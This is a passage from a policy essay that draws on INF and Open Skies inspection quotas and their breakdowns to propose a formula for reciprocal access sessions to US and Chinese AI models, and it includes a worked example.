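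Moscow received nothing in exchange for this clause, not even a symbolic equivalent such as Magna, Utah. This may be because the requests were easy to satisfy and brought no foreigners onto a base. Thirty Americans living at a missile factory were much more visible, and the Soviet government would have found them harder to explain at home without Soviet officers living in Utah.

### Whether the matching was fair

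If fairness means that both sides learned equally useful things, Magna was not a fair counterpart to Votkinsk. The United States had no factory that raised the same doubt as Votkinsk, so choosing another plant would not have made the exchange fair.

But Moscow controlled the cause of the unequal scrutiny. The Soviet Union wanted to keep building a missile that looked like a banned one, and it accepted monitoring in exchange for that exception. Soviet negotiators even proposed the imaging devices themselves. On this view, monitoring Votkinsk alone would have been fair, and adding Magna only made the arrangement look better. The main objection is that the Soviet Union was already entitled to build the missile, the SS-25, because it lay outside the treaty's range limits, whether or not it looked like an SS-20. Still, the resemblance created the doubt, and the side that creates a doubt can usually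 provide proof most easily.

Appearances mattered to the Americans too. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article from the treaty's early days, argued that years of claims about Soviet cheating had convinced the public that only on-site inspection could prevent it. Inspection therefore had to be prominent for political reasons, whatever its technical value. If that is right, some American inspections were also for show.

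Apart from its role in missile verification, the Soviet post at Magna, Utah, probably gave the American inspectors at Votkinsk somewhat better living and working conditions. Each side had people living under the other's control, so bad treatment at one plant could lead to bad treatment at the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* names reciprocal treatment and adherence to the treaty as the two principles that guided American decisions. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah. In April 1989, the two sites had their permanent housing ready within about two weeks of each other.

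Two states with AI models could easily repeat the Magna arrangement. Suppose one state's newest model raises a specific worry, for example that it can find and exploit flaws in the other's computer networks. The other state has no comparable model, so it offers access to an old one that its company has withdrawn from sale. Each side gets one access session, but the first state learns almost nothing from its own. The exchange might still be worthwhile if the first state could not otherwise accept a visit to its newest model. Counting the two sessions as equal when setting the next year's quota would be a mistake.

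The INF Treaty also contains a more honest way to write an unequal obligation. It tied factory monitoring to whether a look-alike missile was being assembled. After the second year, if nobody had assembled one for twelve months, both sides would lose the right to monitor a factory. The Soviet Union could thus have ended the monitoring at Votkinsk by stopping SS-25 production, but it would also have lost the right to monitor the Magna plant. It did not stop production, and INF monitoring ended at both plants on 31 May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights expired.

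START gave neither side a substitute. It allowed the Americans to watch Votkinsk and a factory at Pavlograd in Ukraine, and the Russians to watch a plant at Promontory, Utah, that assembled the long-range Peacekeeper missile. When a factory stopped making missiles, the right to watch it could end. The Americans left Pavlograd in 1995. The Russian right at Promontory lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the Peacekeeper. In 2007, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, up to 30 American monitors were still at Votkinsk and there were no Russian monitors at any American plant. A rule that applied equally to both countries led to this difference because only Russia was still building the missiles it covered.

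## How the quotas were used and how they broke down

Both sides used their full INF quotas during the treaty's first six years. The figures in the table come from the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). "Soviet" includes the successor states after 1991.

| Type of inspection | American | Soviet |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Destruction of missiles | 137 | 109 |
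| Closure of a site | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice, under the yearly quota | 105 | 105 |
| Total without factory monitoring | 459 | 275 |
| Factory monitoring | 290 | 279 |

Each side was allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years and 15 a year for three more, and both used all 105. The number of other visits depended on what each side had declared. The Americans made 354 of these and the Soviet side made 170. The agency's baseline figures are three higher for each side than Harahan's, probably because the two sources classified a few visits differently.

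Officials gave three different sets of totals when inspections ended in 2001. Ambassador Steven Steiner, the American representative in the Special Verification Commission, said at a ceremony in Moscow that the United States had made 540 inspections and the other parties 311 (International Information Programs, *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections*, 2001). The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), published five days earlier, gives these figures as 851 and 540. It probably lists the joint total as the American one, since 540 and 311 add up to 851. A Russian general gave 770 American and 440 Russian inspections in Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001), but it is unclear what he was counting.

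Steiner's figure of 540 American inspections is close to what the earlier data imply. The United States had carried out 459 by mid-1994 and had 80 short-notice inspections left, which makes 539. The same calculation for Russia and its partners gives 355, but Steiner's figure is 311. If both counts used the same method, Russia and its partners left 44 of their last 80 short-notice inspections unused, and used about three quarters of their quota of 185 over the whole thirteen years. The cost of sending teams abroad in the 1990s may explain this. There was also little left to see at American sites, which had held no missiles for years.

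### Flights under Open Skies

The Open Skies quotas went largely unused. According to *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef 2020), there had been more than 1,500 flights since 2002, almost a third of them over Russia and Belarus. Leaving out 2018, when there were no quota flights, the average was about 85 a year, compared with the 225 that the passive quotas at signature would have allowed.

The two largest parties had equal quotas, but their figures differed. The first two rows of the next table show flights that the yearly distribution allowed, and the last two show flights that took place.

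| Period | American flights over Russia and Belarus | Their flights over the United States |
|---|---|---|
| First distribution (allowed) | 8 | 4 |
| 2005 (allowed) | 8 | 2 |
| 2017 (flown) | 16 | 7 |
| 2018 (flown) | 0 | 0 |

*The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (Spitzer, 2018) reports that in 2017 Russia flew all 42 flights in its active quota, covering 28 NATO states, and the United States made 16 flights over Russia and Belarus. Russia used only a sixth of the flights the United States had to accept, and the United States left up to 26 of its own 42 unused.

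Much of the American quota was unusable in practice. NATO members had agreed, at Washington's suggestion, not to fly over one another, and Hungary and Romania had to end their bilateral Open Skies agreement when they joined the alliance. The treaty's limit on concentration, as the American government read it, allowed the United States at most 21 flights over Russia and Belarus. It could have used the other 21 only over the few members outside NATO, such as Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia. The 16 flights of 2017 were therefore a fairly full use of the 21 that mattered most.

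The United States never planned to use all 42 flights. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, written before the treaty took effect, reports that the Senate suggested flying less because the cost of the aircraft might outweigh the benefit. Most observers also expected the flights to add little to what American satellites already showed.

Aircraft were a further constraint. The two American Open Skies planes dated from the 1960s, and Spitzer reports that technical failures cut several missions short. Allies shared aircraft, and between 2002 and 2019 European states and Canada made 57 flights on American planes, while the United States made 89 shared flights on European ones. In 2018, after Russia had built two new planes, Congress approved $222 million for two American ones. Flying was the treaty's main expense. By comparison, the Open Skies Consultative Commission cost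 its members about €660,000 in 2019, by Graef's estimate, and the American share was about an eighth.

The quota was most useful in a crisis. After fighting began in eastern Ukraine in 2014, Western states made some twenty flights over the Russian side of the border between April and July, nearly half the number that Russia and Belarus had to accept in a year.

### Georgia and the year without flights

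The first lasting restriction came from a disagreement about where Russia's border with Georgia, a treaty member, ended. Article VI of the Open Skies treaty kept observation aircraft at least ten kilometres from the border of any state that was not a party. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. In May 2010 it rejected the route of an American-Romanian flight that would have come within ten kilometres of Abkhazia.

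Russia's position followed from its recognition of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as states, but no other member recognised them. The others regarded both as part of Georgia, which was a party, so the ten-kilometre rule did not apply. Neither side could concede on the flights without appearing to concede on sovereignty. The same problem arose in reverse in 2014, when Russia invited members to fly over Crimea and they refused, because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian.

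In April 2012 Georgia announced that it would no longer admit any flight with Russian participation and would not fly over Russia either. Spitzer points out that the treaty has no provision for suspending one's duties towards a single member. Russia had flown over Georgia once a year from 2004 to 2011, each time with the United Kingdom, even after the 2008 war.

In October 2017 Russia requested a flight over Georgia for the following year, as it had in earlier years, but this time neither government backed down. Georgia refused to approve the whole distribution of flights for 2018. From 1 January no member flew a quota flight, and crews kept up their skills on training flights. In March Russia offered to reopen the border strip if Georgia admitted Russian observers, but this did not resolve the dispute. The members did not agree on a distribution for 2019 until October 2018, after Russia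 had dropped its request.

This failure had a political cause, but one disputed flight stopped about a hundred others because of the way the members allocated quotas. Under the treaty's fallback, the previous year's distribution stands for any country whose flights are in dispute, which should have confined the disruption to Georgia. The fallback probably did not work because the members had come to approve each year's flights as a single package, so an objection to any part blocked all the flights. The need for consensus had already kept the Consultative Commission from taking any decisions from January 2011 to July 2012, because Greece wanted every agenda to mention Cyprus's application to join and Turkey objected.

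A treaty between two states about AI models would have no third member like Georgia, but it could have the same weakness if the two sides had to renew all access sessions together each year. A dispute about one model would then suspend inspection of all of them. Letting the undisputed sessions go ahead would be safer.

### Kaliningrad and the American response

Until 2014, visitors flying from Kubinka could decide how much of their 5,000-kilometre allowance to fly over Kaliningrad, a small, heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In June of that year Russia limited them to 500 kilometres over the region, saying that a Polish flight in April had taken a zigzag route and disrupted the local airport.

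According to Graef, Russia argued that the number of flights had not changed and that 500 kilometres was enough to observe the region properly. The argument has some merit. At the widest strip the treaty allowed, 50 kilometres on either side of the aircraft, a 500-kilometre flight could photograph 50,000 square kilometres, more than three times the area of Kaliningrad. But a small aircraft flying low under cloud can photograph only a much narrower strip, and the visitors had previously decided how long to observe the region.

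The other members also had the better legal case. The treaty set maximum flight distances from each airfield and did not provide for a separate limit on part of a country's mainland flights. Its special procedures covered only territories more than 600 kilometres from the mainland, and Kaliningrad is closer. Graef suggested lowering that threshold, which would have replaced Russia's decision with a negotiated rule.

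This failure had more to do with quota design than the Georgian one did. Russia kept its promise of 42 flights but made some of them less useful. Such a change doesn't affect the number of visits, so drafters have to protect the content of each visit separately. With AI models, a host could accept every access session it owed but shorten each from a week to a day.

In September 2017 the United States responded by telling the Consultative Commission that, from the start of 2018, it would limit the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and close overnight accommodation at two air bases that Russian crews used. It called these "Treaty compliant measures" to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia then cut the number of airfields open to American aircraft. Congress made such countermeasures a condition for spending money on the new American planes in 2019.

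Russia had complaints that predated this exchange. It said the United States had refused entry to an An-30B, a Russian observation aircraft, in 2015. It also objected that Britain and France closed their overseas territories to flights, and that Britain, Norway and Canada set minimum altitudes too high for some of its sensors. Graef found the complaint about the An-30B surprising, because that aircraft has too short a range for normal flights over North America. Russia had wanted to use it only while its long-range plane was under repair. The official who listed these complaints said they were not the focus of attention.

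The two sides also disagreed about individual flights. In 2019 Russia refused to let an American-Canadian flight observe a military exercise. The United States called this a violation, while Russia cited flight safety and said the Americans had turned down another time slot. The treaty was meant to make armies visible, so an exercise is one of the worst times to refuse a flight, and an alternative date is of little use once the exercise is over.

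### The American exit

Davis writes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the State Department's yearly compliance reports from 2005 to 2017 expressed serious concern about Russia but did not formally declare it in violation. The 2018 report, the first that the Trump administration drafted in full, formally declared a violation. On 21 May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave in six months unless Russia returned to full compliance. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November.

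Russia denied any violation. Most American allies agreed with Washington that Russia had violated the treaty but not on how to respond. Twelve European governments said in a joint statement that they regretted the decision and would continue to apply the treaty. According to Davis, no other party suggested that Russia's restrictions were serious enough to endanger the treaty.

Russia's restrictions seem too small to explain the American withdrawal on their own. Kaliningrad makes up less than a thousandth of the area of Russia and Belarus, and in February 2020 Russia let the United States, Estonia and Lithuania fly 505 kilometres over it. A defender of the withdrawal could reply that tolerating small violations invites larger ones. But the United States had less to lose than its allies because it had satellites, and the timing suggests that the administration wanted to leave whatever Russia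 did. It gave six months' notice in May, which put the exit before a new president could take office, and it ignored a law that required it to inform Congress 120 days in advance.

Withdrawal from a treaty between two states ends both sides' rights together, but Open Skies had many members. When the United States left, it lost its flights over Russia, while Russia could still fly over American bases in Germany or Italy. A group of retired European commanders and defence ministers had warned of this imbalance a week or so before the United States announced its withdrawal.

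The quota system itself kept working well. In October 2020 the members agreed on the flights for 2021, and Russia moved its flights over the United States, about six a year, to Europe.

### Russia's demand and its exit

Russia now feared that NATO members would pass their photographs of Russia to the United States. In November 2020 its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, asked the remaining treaty members to promise, in writing and with legal force, not to send the United States data from flights over Russia and not to close any part of their territory to Russian flights because American bases stood there. The second demand, like Bulganin's complaint in 1955, concerned American bases abroad.

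The treaty already reserved the images for members, so Russia was formally asking for little. It submitted a draft decision to the Consultative Commission on 11 December. On 22 December, well before the Commission was due to discuss the draft, Russia threatened to begin withdrawing unless the other members accepted it by 1 January. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum and offered to continue talking. Graef also notes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia had by then stopped its own flights and imposed quarantine rules that made inspections of Russia nearly impossible.

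It is doubtful that Russia feared a leak. American satellites could photograph the same bases as well or better, and Graef had argued before the exit that Moscow cared more about its standing beside the United States than about the pictures. Still, Russia's objection had some merit, because NATO governments routinely share intelligence and nobody could check a promise not to copy a digital file. The Americans might have kept receiving images of Russia after Russia had lost its view of the United States. The treaty gave every member access to every photograph, but its drafters had not worked out how to police that rule after a member left. An AI agreement under which allies share test results would need to settle this beforehand.

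For some months, Russia was willing to stay in the treaty if the new Biden administration rejoined. Joe Biden had condemned the US withdrawal as a candidate, but rejoining required the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and in March 2021 the State Department told allies that Russia was violating the treaty and that rejoining would send the wrong message. The United States told Russia on 27 May that it would not rejoin. Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, and Russia's membership ended on 18 December 2021.

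Both withdrawals were political decisions, not protests against the size or equality of the quotas. Even the 2018 dispute was over a single flight. The quota rules did, however, make it easier to strip a visit of its value and to block a whole year's programme.

### The remaining members

At the end of 2021 the Open Skies treaty was still in force among 32 states, which had promised to keep applying it. But it had lost most of its purpose, since nearly a third of all flights, and more than half of Canada's, had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members still did not fly over one another. Graef expected interest to shift to Ukraine, Belarus, Georgia and Bosnia.

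The members had not agreed on flights for 2022. At the quota conference in October, some had applied to fly over Russia, which was about to leave the treaty and refused. Belarus had not decided whether to stay, but it would neither make nor receive flights in 2022 because it had relied on Russian aircraft and sensors, and the treaty listed only Russian airfields for the two countries. Sweden was going to stop lending its aircraft to other members, although new German and Romanian planes were on the way.

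### The 9M729 dispute

The INF Treaty ended over a cruise missile that Russia developed after the treaty's inspections lapsed in 2001. Once they ended, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*, the remaining checks were satellites and other intelligence, along with START monitoring at Votkinsk, a plant that assembled ballistic missiles.

In July 2014 the United States declared that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out the American and Russian accounts. According to Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, development probably began by the mid-2000s. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty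 allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which the treaty allowed for short-range weapons. Each kind of test looked lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a missile of banned range that could be fired from a mobile launcher.

Russia denied that the missile had ever flown that far. It described the 9M729 as an improved version of a permitted missile for its Iskander launchers and said that its longest flight, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press, but American and other NATO officials did not attend. Russian officials said the missile was slightly longer than its predecessor because it had a larger warhead and a new guidance system.

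The American account is more convincing than the Russian one, though outsiders cannot fully check it because the United States never published its flight data. The American account explains why the tests looked lawful for so long, and two administrations of different parties stood by it. Russia did not acknowledge the missile's existence until the United States had published its name.

Moscow charged in return that the United States used target missiles with banned ranges to test its missile defences, flew armed drones that amounted to cruise missiles, and had installed interceptor launchers in Romania that could also fire cruise missiles. Washington replied that its reviews had found all three programmes lawful. The charge about targets is weak because the treaty banned only weapons and exempted interceptors. The charge about the Romanian launchers is more serious because they were the same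 MK-41 type that the American navy uses on its ships, and a neighbouring country could not tell from outside what a launcher held.

At a last meeting in Geneva in January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the Americans would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Soviet officers had been stationed in Utah under a similar reciprocal arrangement. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. President Donald Trump had already announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's violation. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

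### Whether more visits would have found the missile

Even if the INF quota had continued at ten inspections a year, inspectors would have had no right to visit the places where Russia designed and built the 9M729, because unlisted sites and missile factories were closed to them. They might have been able to inspect Kapustin Yar, where Russia tested the missile and where the Soviet Union had blown up SS-20s under the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists describes short-notice inspections as covering any INF site, "active or closed", which would seem to include Kapustin Yar.

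American intelligence knew of the tests at Kapustin Yar from the start, so an inspection team could have gone there every year instead of choosing sites at random. If inspectors had chosen at random among the 130 original Soviet sites, the chance of visiting Kapustin Yar at least once between 2008, when testing began, and 2015, when it ended, would have been 1 − (120/130)⁸, or about 47 per cent.

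The Americans lacked proof of what they were seeing. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, testified that in the early years the United States did not know the missile was ground-launched, because Russia could lawfully have been testing one for ships. The best argument that a continued quota would have helped is that an inspection team might have happened to find the missile on a mobile launcher and settled the question sooner. But the hosts would have had about a day's warning, counting the notice before landing and the hours allowed for travel to the site, and that is enough time to drive a launcher away.

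Tape measures would have been little use in determining the 9M729's range, even to a team standing next to the missile. The missile was new and had no entry in the treaty's data, and the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until its fuel ran out. Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, gave the same reason for rejecting the Russian display in 2019, saying that an inspection could not "confirm the distance that missile can travel."

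Continuing the quota would probably not have settled the dispute over the range of Russia's new missile, though it might have deterred Russia from testing at a listed site. The quota's expiry did less harm than the limits on where inspectors could go and what they could measure, which were design choices that suited the missiles of 1987. Russia's decision to build a new missile was political, and more visits would not have changed it. A rule requiring each side to exhibit new missiles and share their flight-test data would have addressed the range question more directly. AI evaluators have an advantage because they can run a model to find out what it can do, whereas INF inspectors could not have asked Russia to launch the missile.

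## A quota formula for mutual access to AI models

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed letting the other test its AI models, and nobody seems to have published a yearly quota for such tests. But the two governments have discussed AI several times since 2024, and researchers have written a good deal about how rivals could verify compliance with an AI agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

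The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, officials from both countries discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from misusing the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, and that Beijing wanted to talk because of this lead.

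Xi visited Washington in September. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two governments had just held a dialogue on AI. After the visit, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. The official fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), promises relations based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". That phrase covers the whole relationship, including trade, so it doesn't commit either side to equal access to AI models.

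Bessent came closest to the subject of model access on 10 November, when he told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is much less than exchanging access, because each government would learn how the other tests models but not what the other's models can do.

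Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The evidence for the military pledge is therefore mainly one American official's account. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would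 monitor compliance.

The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details on their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An agreement between two governments would fit that position more easily than an international agency would.

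### What researchers have proposed

Researchers have written much more about how to check compliance with an AI agreement than about how many checks each side should get. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. It also finds that researchers have not examined many questions of implementation in detail. The number of inspections is one such question.

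Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider five families of possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where several of them work, describes the ideal as a scheme that shows one party the other is following the rules while protecting both parties' most important secrets. Under such a scheme, quotas would hardly matter, because a check that revealed only compliance could take place every day. Quotas are useful when checks reveal more than compliance, because they limit the damage.

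How long inspection quotas would be needed depends on when better verification tools are ready. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them. A government that wanted an agreement before the tools were ready would have to accept inspectors, and would then want to limit their number.

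A different approach has an international body carry out inspections. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let a technical body require tests of declared models, but member states would have no access to models they had not trained unless the owner granted it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the methods of a similar body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, one by one with the needs of AI governance.

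An international body has a clear advantage because a rival never handles the model. But both states would have to trust its staff, and the draft treaty lets the body's director-general share detailed information with members or the public to reduce the risk of human extinction. Washington and Beijing would also have to set up the body first. The INF and Open Skies parties did without an international inspectorate, and two hostile governments may find it easier to exchange visits than to trust the same agency.

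*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the view that national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, may get deep access only to models developed in their own country. Foreign evaluators would then probably start by prompting the models. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies, finds that past agreements tried to balance power between nations "based on geography and geopolitical importance". This fits the Open Skies quotas well, but it does not give a treaty drafter a specific number.

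### Building the clause

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to give each other access to their AI models. The rules below adapt provisions of the INF and Open Skies treaties, and the numbers are illustrative.

Each side would declare every model above an agreed threshold, as the INF parties declared their missile sites. The simplest measure for the threshold is *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model, because the developer knows it before anyone tests the model. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so each side should also declare any smaller model that its developer's tests have shown to have a named dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. The INF parties updated their data every six months, but a company could train and release a model in that time. A better rule would require a report within 30 days after training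 ends, and always before release.

The other side would then get one access session with each declared model. This copies the INF baseline round, in which the length of each side's list determined the number of visits and the parties did not have to agree on a ratio.

After that, each side would get the same number of further sessions a year, Q, and could use them on any of the other side's declared models. The visitors would name the model only shortly before the session, as INF inspectors named a site only after landing. These sessions matter more than return visits to a missile base did, because a developer can retrain a model after the first session. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also points out that someone may discover a new way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better.

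If n_A and n_B are the numbers of models the two sides declare in a given year, the sessions each must host are

H_A = n_A + Q

H_B = n_B + Q

In the first year, n counts every model on the list, and in later years it counts only the new ones. The number of yearly sessions is the same for both parties, while the number of first sessions is proportional to size, so the total falls between an equal quota and a proportional one.

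The next rule changes the length of the yearly sessions. Open Skies allowed longer flights over larger countries, and the clause could allow longer sessions in larger AI programmes. If P is the size of a programme and L the length of one yearly session in it, then

L_A / L_B = (P_A / P_B)^s

For the size exponent s, the clause can start from about 0.57, the value obtained by comparing the permitted flight distance over Russia and Belarus with that over the United States. The only reason to use that number is that two rivals once accepted its effect. The session in the smaller programme would have a fixed length, and the formula would set the length of the session in the larger one.

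As well as setting the number of days in a session, the clause would have to guarantee a minimum amount of text that visitors could send and receive each day. Otherwise a host could honour every date but run the model so slowly that the visitors got few answers, much as Russia accepted flights over Kaliningrad but shortened them. A session that fell short of this minimum through the host's fault would not count against Q.

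No more than half of Q should fall on one developer, unless that developer trained more than half of its country's declared models, in which case the limit should rise to the same share of Q. The limit of half adapts the INF limit for basing countries, but without the exception it would work badly in a state with one dominant company. If one company had trained three of B's four declared models, A could use only five of its ten sessions on those three and would have to use the other five on the remaining model. With the exception, A could use seven sessions at the larger company.

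Some models would need deeper examination than others. The two sides might agree that a model able to attack computer networks should be open to partial internal access. If only A had such a model, B could name a substitute for A to examine at the same depth, as the Soviet side monitored a former missile plant in Utah. These deeper sessions would count against Q, and both sides would lose the right to them if neither had a model of that class, not counting the substitute, for twelve months.

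The yearly quota, Q, would start at 75 per cent of its full value, rounded down, as the Open Skies quotas did. The reduction would apply only to Q, because the first round is meant to examine every model.

### A worked case

Suppose that A declares 12 models, B declares 4, and Q is 10. The table compares the clause with its two simpler alternatives.

| Rule | Sessions A hosts | Sessions B hosts | Per model in A | Per model in B | Size exponent |
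|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal yearly quota only | 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Strict proportion, half a session per model | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clause, first year at full quota | 22 | 14 | 1.83 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| Clause, first year at 75 per cent | 19 | 11 | 1.58 | 2.75 | 0.50 |

Under the clause, each of B's models gets nearly twice as many sessions as each of A's, compared with three times as many under the equal quota. The clause's exponent of 0.41 is close to the 0.38 that fitted the Open Skies quotas across all members, but this is a coincidence resulting from the numbers chosen.

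If the worry is a single dangerous model, the chance that it is examined matters more than the averages. Suppose the visitors choose models at random and don't repeat one until they have seen them all. Under strict proportion, each side has a 50 per cent chance of examining a particular model in a given year. Under an equal quota, A is certain to examine it, while B has an 83 per cent chance. Under the clause, both are certain to examine it at least once, because the first round includes every declared model.

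The formula's advantage over an equal quota shrinks in later years. If A declared six new models in the second year and B declared two, A would host 16 sessions and B 12, an exponent of about 0.26. Inspections under the INF Treaty also became more equal after the first round, but its parties could not add missiles. In an AI agreement, the proportional part would continue as long as companies kept training new models.

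Longer sessions in the larger programme partly offset the difference in size. If A's programme is three times the size of B's, A's yearly sessions last 3^0.57 times as long as B's, or about 1.9 times. If a session in B lasts 10 working days, one in A lasts about 19 (18.7 before rounding). B's evaluators would then have 187 days in A, or 15.6 per model, and A's evaluators would have 100 days in B, or 25 per model. Each of B's models would therefore get 1.6 times as many days of yearly sessions as each of A's, and three times as many sessions.

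If every first-round session lasts five days on both sides, A would host 247 working days of visits in the first year and B 120. A working year has about 250 days, so a single team of B's evaluators would be in A almost permanently. This resembles the resident monitoring at Votkinsk more than a series of inspections, and A might reasonably ask for a smaller Q, shorter sessions or several teams working at once.

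### Who gains from each rule

The equal quota favors A. Its evaluators can see each of B's models two or three times a year, while B's evaluators cannot see all of A's models even once. B would prefer a proportional quota, under which A hosts three sessions for every one that B hosts. Each side can call its preferred rule fair, A because both sides get the same number of visits and B because each model gets the same number of visits.

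By its own account, the United States would be A. Trump ranked it first in AI and China second at his press conference of 20 November, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Washington would therefore be in the position Moscow was in at the 1990 Open Skies talks, when Moscow had the most to open and asked for equal and smaller quotas. American negotiators argued for proportional quotas then, but their successors would have good reason to argue for equal ones.

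American officials already talk about AI negotiations much as Soviet officials talked about overflights. According to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Emirati news report in Arabic, Trump said in September that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead. Khrushchev likewise saw inspection as a way for the United States to gather intelligence. A leader with this suspicion would probably ask, as Moscow did, for fewer and less revealing visits.

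Beijing could argue against equal quotas. The same Global Times article calls talks on nuclear arms between China, Russia and the United States "neither fair nor realistic" while China's arsenal is so much smaller. That argument is about limits on weapons and would need some adapting for inspections, but a government that objects to equal treatment of unequal arsenals could easily object to an equal number of sessions for 12 models and for 4. Beijing could also use the argument to refuse any sessions until it had caught up, which would be worse for a treaty than a dispute over the ratio.

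The comparison with Moscow is not exact. A flight over Siberia did not teach the Americans how to build a better air force, but a long session with A's leading model might help B improve its own model, which gives A a reason to resist deeper access. A's evaluators would also probably be more experienced and so might learn more in a day, which gives B a reason to ask for more time.

In return, A gets to examine models it knows little about, much as Moscow gained flights over the United States by opening Siberia. AsiaOne reported Bessent's complaint that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. If he is right, sessions with China's unreleased models could give the United States some warning of the next dangerous ones. The clause would give A 14 sessions with B's four models in the first year. A government worried about those models might find that worth hosting eight more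 sessions than it conducts.

A could also tell its public that the yearly quota was equal, and that it hosted more first sessions only because it had more models.

### Splitting and merging models

If the treaty measures the size of a programme by the number of models declared, a state could change its obligations without changing anything in its data centres, by listing the versions of one model as one entry or as ten. The next table shows the effect in the worked case if one side does this. The last column is the total time that B's evaluators have for their ten yearly sessions in A.

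| What changes | A hosts | B hosts | B's days in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 14 | 187 |
| A splits 12 models into 24 | 34 | 14 | 278 |
| B splits 4 models into 8 | 22 | 18 | 126 |
| A merges 12 models into 6 | 16 | 14 | 126 |
| B merges 4 models into 2 | 22 | 12 | 278 |

Either side loses by splitting entries on its list and gains by merging them. If B doubles its list, it hosts four more sessions and its own evaluators lose a third of their time in A, because its programme now looks larger. If B halves its list, it hosts two fewer sessions and gains 91 days in A. An equal quota alone would encourage splitting, since a longer list carries no penalty and spreads the visitors more thinly.

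The best defence is to define what counts as one model. The treaty could count all models that come from the same original training run as one, and let the visitors choose any version to inspect. A state that declared two separate runs as one model would then have made a false declaration, which is a much clearer offence than generous counting. A developer might avoid new entries by training the same model further for years, so a model should count as new once its extra training has used more than an agreed share of the original compute.

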